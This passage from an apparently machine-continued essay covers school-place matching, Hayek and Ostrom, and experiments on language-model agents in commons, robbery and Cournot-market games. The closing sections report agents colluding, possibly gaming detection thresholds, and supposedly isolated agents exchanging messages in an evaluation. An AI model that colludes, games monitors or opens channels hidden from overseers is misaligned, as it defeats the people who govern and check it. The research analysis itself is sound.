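The economists Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Parag Pathak and Alvin Roth helped the city design a replacement, first used for pupils entering in 2004. Pupils rank up to 12 programmes, and a computer makes at most one offer to each, using a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Every pupil applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. Each school then compares its new applicants with those it has kept, and no place is final until the applications stop.

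Suppose three schools, X, Y and Z, have one place each. Ana and Cleo prefer X, then Y, then Z, while Ben prefers Y, then X, then Z. School X ranks Ben first, Ana second and Cleo third, and school Y ranks Cleo first, Ben second and Ana third. School Z will take anyone.

1. Ana and Cleo apply to X, which keeps Ana. Ben applies to Y, which keeps him.
2. Cleo applies to Y, which prefers her and rejects Ben.
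3. Ben applies to X, which prefers him and rejects Ana.
4. Ana applies to Y, which rejects her, and then gets the place at Z.

Cleo lost nothing by trying X first. If Y had permanently given Ben its place in the first round, she would have ended up at Z, and would have done better to pretend Y was her favourite. With the new procedure, no pupil can gain by misstating their order of preference, provided they can list every school they would accept.

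In the first year, the number of pupils sent to a school they had not listed fell from about 30,000 to about 3,000, though part of this improvement may have come from letting pupils list 12 programmes instead of five. In *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment* (2017), Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Nikhil Agarwal used rankings to estimate how much pupils valued different schools. They found that the new system achieved 80% of the largest possible gain in total welfare over sending everyone to a neighbourhood school. That figure does not measure the gain over the system the city replaced. Pupils whom the old system would probably have sent to an unlisted school gained the most.

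The match can leave students with places they would rather trade. In the example, Ben gets X and Cleo gets Y, though each would prefer the other's place. Letting them swap would violate X's ranking, because X ranks Ana above Cleo. The match also can't create more places at good schools.

This success seems to contradict Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner can gather the knowledge on which good decisions depend. Much of it concerns local, temporary circumstances, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine, that only people on the spot know about. Hayek thought prices could put this knowledge to use. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and buyers around the world use less of it without having to know why it has become scarce.

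New York's computer can assign school places without data on why families prefer one school to another, because their rankings already reflect reasons such as a long bus journey or a brother in the year above. The designers decided how to combine the rankings and left each family to judge which school would suit its child. The match is therefore consistent with Hayek's point about local knowledge, even though a central office runs it. It works less well for knowledge that families cannot express in a list, or that they acquire after the deadline.

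Ostrom treats every policy as an experiment that may fail, because nobody can be sure that a new rule will improve matters. Many local groups trying different rules can learn more than a single central office can, while larger bodies settle conflicts between the groups and compare their results.

### What carries over to artificial learners

Artificial agents can reproduce the original problem. Ostrom describes simulations in which Deadman (1997) gave agents rules of thumb like those of the people in the fishery game. The agents' returns rose and collapsed in the same way. They performed near the equilibrium when each had 10 tokens, but gained almost nothing from the resource when each had 25.

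Talk is much less likely to carry over to learning agents. It worked on people partly because most of them kept their promises and minded being scolded. A program that maximises its own reward has no reason to keep a promise that nobody enforces, and an insult doesn't lower its reward. Talk can still help in a Stag Hunt by showing each agent that the other intends to cooperate, but it can't help in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where agents would need binding contracts.

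Punishment by other agents is also harder to rely on. In Gürerk and colleagues' game, a member of a group of 12 gains about 17.3 tokens by keeping all 20 of its tokens. Making this unprofitable takes 6 punishment tokens, which remove 18 from the offender. If the offender then contributes fully, each other member gains about 2.7 per round, so a far-sighted punisher recovers its 6 tokens in three rounds. But each member would do better if somebody else paid for the punishment. Baumann (2022) notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that enforcing norms often creates this second free-rider problem. The designer of a marketplace can avoid it by imposing the fines itself.

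Monitoring works well for learning agents too, since an operator can often log every action easily. Where the operator can't, the Alanya fishers' method may be useful. If agents take turns with a valuable resource, the next in line has a selfish reason to report one that overstays.

Graduated penalties need to change for learning agents, because people may treat a small first fine as a warning, but a reward maximiser compares it with the gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, defecting gains 1. If the penalty is 0.5 for the first offence in every ten rounds and 3 for any further one, the agent will offend once every ten rounds and keep the extra 0.5, while the pair's joint reward falls by 2 each time. The first penalty therefore has to exceed 1, but it can still be smaller than later ones, to spare agents that defect by accident while exploring. Baumann's thesis proposes something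 similar for the agents themselves, which would roughly match their opponents' level of cooperation instead of answering every lapse with full defection.

Local knowledge matters at least as much among learning agents as among people, because an operator rarely knows what each customer's program is for. The operator can ask for rankings, as New York does, or run different rules in separate parts of the marketplace and compare the results.

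Crowding-out in the strict sense requires a motive besides reward. A Q-learner has no such motive for a fine to weaken, so Hume's maxim suits it better than it suits people. But the selfish explanation of the Haifa result requires only an agent that is deterred by an unknown penalty and learns from the fine that the penalty is mild. A program that reasons about what the operator might do could respond in the same way. Fines could also crowd out the motives of the people who own the programs. A company that has told its program never to cancel an order, because it thinks cancelling is wrong, may respond to a cancellation fee of 10 by telling the program to cancel whenever that saves more than 10.

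## Testing designs on populations of language-model agents

A Q-learner is self-interested because its programmer put only its own reward into the update formula. A language-model agent chooses its actions by producing text and usually has no such formula. In most experiments, its internal parameters stay fixed, and it receives its earnings only as figures in its prompt, the text it is given before each decision. It can still count as a learning agent because the prompt includes a record of earlier rounds and its choices change with that record. But its goal isn't written in its code, so a designer has to find out whether it is self-interested before drawing conclusions from how it responds to a rule.

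### Where a language model's self-interest comes from

An agent's behavior depends on its model's training, the role in its prompt and the task its principal sets. Suppose a developer has trained a model to be honest, a researcher casts it as a ruthless trader, and a customer asks it to sell a bicycle for the best price. If the agent hides a fault in the brakes, the training, the role or the task could be responsible. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others fixed. Running several models on the same prompt shows the effect of training, and running one model with different roles or tasks shows the effect of the prompt.

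In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had several models play the same public goods game with prompts that stated no goal. Average contributions ranged from 5.4 to 18.7 tokens out of 20, and the natural explanation is that the models differ. The researchers also rewrote the prompt as a story for one cooperative and one uncooperative model, and both behaved much as before.

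Even without a goal, the prompt is not quite neutral, because it calls the situation a public goods game, a term common in economics texts. Agents that drifted into defection cited the Nash equilibrium to justify their choices more often than cooperative agents did, a difference of 32 percentage points. They may have been reproducing the textbook answer about what a rational player does.

Cooperation can also come from a mistake. The reasoning Llama-3.3-70B generated for a full contribution included the claim that higher project earnings would raise its own payoff. In a group of seven, each token contributed returns only $1.6/7 \approx 0.23$ to the contributor, so contributing lowers the contributor's payoff unless the others reward it. A designer who relies on this mistake could lose the cooperation when the owner switches to a model that is better at arithmetic.

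Many other experiments prompt agents to maximise profit or put themselves first. This is a reasonable way to test rules against selfish agents, but it doesn't show how the same model would behave for a principal who gave no such instruction.

### A sovereign among robbers

In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Dai, Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce Hobbes's argument with nine agents run by GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Each agent starts with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and eats 1 unit of food a day. Once a day it can farm, trade, donate or rob.

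The victim of a robbery either resists or concedes. If it resists, its chance of winning depends only weakly on relative strength. An agent with a strength of 0.9 beats one with 0.5 about 60% of the time, so the agents are roughly equal in Hobbes's sense. If the victim concedes, it permanently becomes the robber's subordinate. A subordinate must let its superior take whatever the superior likes, and the superior is supposed to punish outsiders who rob the subordinate.

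All four runs with the standard settings ended with one agent ruling the other eight. In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, this happened on day 21. Across 85 runs with various settings, robbery fell from 39% of actions before there was a single ruler to less than 4% afterwards. Farming rose from 48% to 74% and trade offers from 13% to 23%. The share of offers accepted hardly changed, going from 33% to 30%.

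The sovereign here is one of the players, rather than part of the environment as in Long's game, and it takes power by what Hobbes calls acquisition. But the rules make a single ruler almost inevitable. Concessions never lapse, and a superior that concedes brings all its subordinates with it, so the number of independent agents can fall but never rise. After eight concessions only one is left. Agents that conceded at random one time in ten would also end up with a single ruler, after an average of 80 robberies between independent agents.

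Part of the peace also follows from the rules, because subordinates cannot resist or act against their superior. The researchers measured peace by the mix of actions, which doesn't show whether the subordinates ate better, since the ruler could take all their food.

The prompt explains much of the robbery. Dai and colleagues told each agent to be self-centred and to value glory, and that it was "not restrained by any ethical considerations". Ten units of land yield an average of 5 units of food per day of farming, five times what an agent eats, although the paper describes the starting position as one of scarcity. The harvest falls short of a day's food only one time in ten, so hunger doesn't explain why the agents began by robbing one another.

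The effects of memory have a similar explanation. Agents normally remembered their last 30 events. When they remembered only the previous day, a single ruler took more than 90 days on average to emerge. Dai and colleagues conclude that memory lets agents learn the advantages of conceding. But their prompt advises victims to concede only after losing many times to the same robber, and an agent that forgets its defeats can't tell when it has lost that often.

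The researchers also varied a sampling setting called top-p, which controls how far a model may stray from its most probable wording. At 0.5, agents only robbed and resisted, and rule by one agent came late or not at all. The most probable response to these prompts was therefore to fight, and peace depended on the model sometimes producing a less probable one. Changing the numbers for aggressiveness and covetousness made little difference, so some parts of the prompts affected the agents more than others.

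GPT-3.5 had very probably learned Hobbes's ideas from its training text, and words such as "glory", "violent death" and "commonwealth" in the prompts could have led it to reproduce them. Long's Q-learners were not trained on text. A control experiment could keep the rules but replace the model with agents that choose at random. If a ruler still emerged about as quickly, the rules would be enough to explain it. A second control could keep the model but describe the rules in neutral words, to test whether the result depends on cues to Hobbes's story.

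### Sharing a lake

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim in 2024 to test whether language-model agents can preserve a shared resource. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes its rules. A lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and the agents fish for at most 12 rounds. In each round, every agent privately chooses a catch. The remaining fish then double, up to that limit, and the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5. Each agent is told to maximise its own long-run harvest. Between rounds, the agents learn what everyone caught and discuss it.

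If five agents each catch 10 units from a lake of 100, the remaining 50 double to 100, so the agents can take 600 units over 12 rounds. If each tries to catch 12 instead, the lake recovers to only 80 after the first round and 40 after the second, and the agents empty it in the third. They catch only 160 units in total, so a group can fail through miscalculation as well as greed.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the resource, mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term consequences of their catches. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that larger closed models survived more often. GovSim also has an optional hint that describes what would happen to the lake if every agent took as much as this one plans to take. The hint can help an agent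 that hasn't worked out the consequences, but it gives a greedy agent no reason to take less.

That distinction affects which remedy a designer should choose, and poor foresight may not be the only problem. *Draining the Energy Commons* cites experiments, the latest from 2026, in which capable models failed to cooperate even when they gave up nothing by coordinating. The paper compares the agents' use of a resource with what a planner acting for the whole group would do. This shows whether sustainable use was possible, which a designer should establish before blaming the agents for a collapse.

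Later versions of the game change who holds power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool, which removes the equality among agents that GovSim shares with Hobbes's state of nature. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* lets the group elect its leaders.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents make their own laws, as many of Ostrom's fishers and farmers did. After each catch, the agents discuss possible rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can penalise large catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. In the hardest version, fishing alone can't keep all five alive. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them.

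Whether those votes were a failure depends on the welfare measure. Expelling one agent may raise the total catch and the number of survivors, but it leaves the worst-off agent with nothing. The researchers could also steer the agents' willingness to make such sacrifices, so a designer can infer little from the voting record about how agents with different prompts would vote.

### Groups that may choose to punish

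Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their game on one by Gürerk and colleagues, in which people chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds without talking, and their labels changed every round. The payoff rules were unchanged.

The researchers ran most models five times, but o3-mini at high effort only once. The table's earnings without punishment are calculated from the 0.6 that each contributed token adds to the group's total. The share of the gap closed is measured from 40, what everyone earns if nobody contributes, to 52, the best attainable.

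| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Earnings without punishment | Actual earnings | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 48.2 | 48.1 | 67% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 51.2 | 46.8 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 48.6 | 45.7 | 48% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 45.6 | 43.7 | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 48.9 | 41.4 | 12% |
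| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 43.2 | 39.8 | −1% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 47.5 | 37.0 | −25% |

Rewards only move tokens between agents, whereas each punishment token destroys four in total. The difference between the two earnings columns should therefore be the amount punishment destroyed. GPT-4o contributed much less than Llama but earned more because it hardly punished. At high effort, o3-mini contributed almost as much as GPT-4o but earned less than it would have if nobody had contributed, because punishment destroyed more than the gain from contributing. Among the Oxford participants, punishment destroyed most of that gain.

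People in the original experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every model rewarded more than it punished, with at most 0.88 punishments per reward. A balance of rewards and punishments tuned to work on people may therefore have quite different effects on these agents.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less than traditional ones. The evidence is mixed. All the reasoning models came from one developer, and two of the five settings had a single run. Within o3-mini, contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although earnings fell from 43.7 to 37.0. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

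The table also doesn't show how much the sanctions helped, because every group in the main experiment could choose them, and the baseline of 40 is what purely selfish players would earn. A run with no option to choose sanctions would show whether GPT-4o would have contributed just as much without them.

### The governance graph

Unlike Q-learners, language-model agents can read written rules. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that designers shouldn't rely on agents to obey them. A model may disregard an instruction that conflicts with a goal, and agents that pass their tests individually may still learn to collude. The paper proposes governing the whole system from outside with a governance graph, a public set of rules that the designer's software enforces while the agents run.

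In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) test this on a market. Their graph shows the few states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can become warned, then fined, then suspended. It returns to active through good behaviour or after time passes, and it can earn credits that reduce its fines. A detection program compares the firms' output with fixed thresholds. An enforcement program then imposes a penalty only if the published graph permits it, and records every step in a log that can be added to but not changed. Owners can therefore check whether the designer kept to its own rules.

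The penalties follow a simple condition. If colluding raises a firm's profit by $\Delta\pi$ per round, the chance $p$ of a penalty times its expected cost $S$ should be at least as large:

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

This resembles the earlier condition for fines under imperfect monitoring, but it omits the chance of penalising an innocent firm. Including that chance would require a larger $S$.

The market is a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Both firms can make both products, but each makes a different one more cheaply than its rival. The firms cannot talk to each other, but they see past quantities and prices, and they are prompted to maximise long-run profit. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found that language-model firms in this kind of market tended to divide it, each concentrating on the product it made more cheaply than its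 rival.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each play against a copy of itself and against each of the others. They ran 90 games without rules, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and 90 under the graph. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
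| Average collusion score (0 = none, 4 = severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Games with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Firms' average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. The ban made little difference overall, but with two copies of GPT-5 Mini the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. This was a fairly weak test of written rules, though, because the ban's text also included an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit.

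It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Firms under the graph received a notice every round with their current status and advice to spread production across both products. The ban contained no such feedback. Sending the same notices without fines would show whether the fines were necessary.

The fines did not deter everyone. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took action in 81 of the 90 games. The ladder also begins with a warning, so a profit-maximising firm can commit a first offence without penalty.

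The most serious problem is the collusion score. It measures how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with a competitive equilibrium. The detection program monitors the same two things, so firms that pass its checks also improve their score, whether or not customers benefit. The demand and costs that Lin and colleagues reported illustrate how this might mislead. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output, and a firm's unit cost is 40 for its cheaper product and 50 for the other.

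| Each firm's output of its cheaper and dearer product | Price | Each firm's profit per round | Collusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (competitive equilibrium) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 (full division of the market) | 70.0 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 38.2 and 21.8 | 70.0 | 1,582 | 0 |
| 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |

In the third row, the firms keep their competitive market shares but both produce less. Customers pay as much as under full division, yet the score is 0. In the last row, customers pay less than in the competitive equilibrium, yet the score indicates severe collusion. This row is plausible because Lin and colleagues reported that firms often settled at roughly 80 and 5. The experiment is therefore good evidence that enforced rules change what these agents do, but it doesn't establish that customers gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues didn't measure consumer welfare,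 and the lower profits partly reflect the fines. They acknowledge that agents might learn to game the thresholds.

### Automating the search for cooperation

A language model can also take the designer's place. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) uses one model to write the program that controls the agents in a game. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, edits the first model's instructions, the feedback it receives on earlier attempts and its library of ready-made functions. The second model then runs the games and keeps a change only if a welfare score rises. It cannot alter the game or the scoring. Over 12 runs, it kept 47 changes and discarded 46.

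The games were Gathering with four agents and Cleanup with ten. In this version of Cleanup, an agent also loses 1 point each time it fires its cleaning beam. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the agents' program, and the table gives averages from two runs per objective. Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same.

| Objective in Cleanup | Total reward per step | Equality | Worst-off agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
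| None (original conditions) | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Highest total reward | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Highest reward for the worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

When the objective was total reward, some agents cleaned permanently while others picked apples. When it was the worst-off agent's reward, the improving model usually proposed a rota in which everyone took turns cleaning. The rota reduced the total by only about 1%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the writer, the same change of objective lowered the total from 3.12 to 2.57, apparently because that model had more trouble programming the rota. In Gathering, where all agents face the same conditions, maximising the total also produced nearly equal rewards.

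Improving everything around the writing model worked better than improving its instructions alone. In the Gemini runs that used the total as the objective, an established method for refining prompts scored 1.34 in Cleanup, less than under the original conditions. Gallego inspected the final versions for attempts to game the score and found none.

But these agents face no social dilemma in the usual sense, because one program controls all of them, like the single policy that played both sides of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A designer could use this method to discover that a rota is worth having, but would still need contracts or penalties to make separate owners follow it. The designer would also need to test those measures with selfish agents.

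### Agents with different owners

Every simulation assumes that the agents have only the powers and connections its designer intended. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another in an evaluation had exchanged messages. Even without an unintended channel, agents may be able to signal to one another through permitted actions, such as the quantities they produce in the Cournot market.

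Most of these experiments also use several copies of one model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives all the agents in a GovSim team the same model so that differences in ability don't create leaders or exploiters. This suits a study of how relationships affect a team, but agents in a marketplace do differ in ability. Vanderschraaf's simulations suggest that even a few exploiters can change the outcome.

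The mixed pairs in the Cournot market are more realistic, since the two models come from different developers. But the researchers gave both firms the same kind of instructions and, apart from the notices, did not change them during the game. Actual owners would write their own instructions and revise them. The owner of a fined firm could read the published graph, work out which patterns trigger a penalty, and direct its program towards the third row of the price table. It could also switch to another model or move to a marketplace with weaker rules. A simulation in which agents cannot leave and owners never respond provides little evidence about whether the rules would survive these responses.

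Researchers could add owners to the experiment: separate teams, human or automated, that each control one agent and receive a prize based only on its earnings. The teams could read the rules, change their prompts or models between games, and withdraw. The researchers would measure welfare, including customers' welfare, before the teams had seen the rules and again after several rounds of revision. If most of the welfare gain from the rules had disappeared by then, the designer would know that they had worked mainly on agents whose owners weren't trying to get round them.
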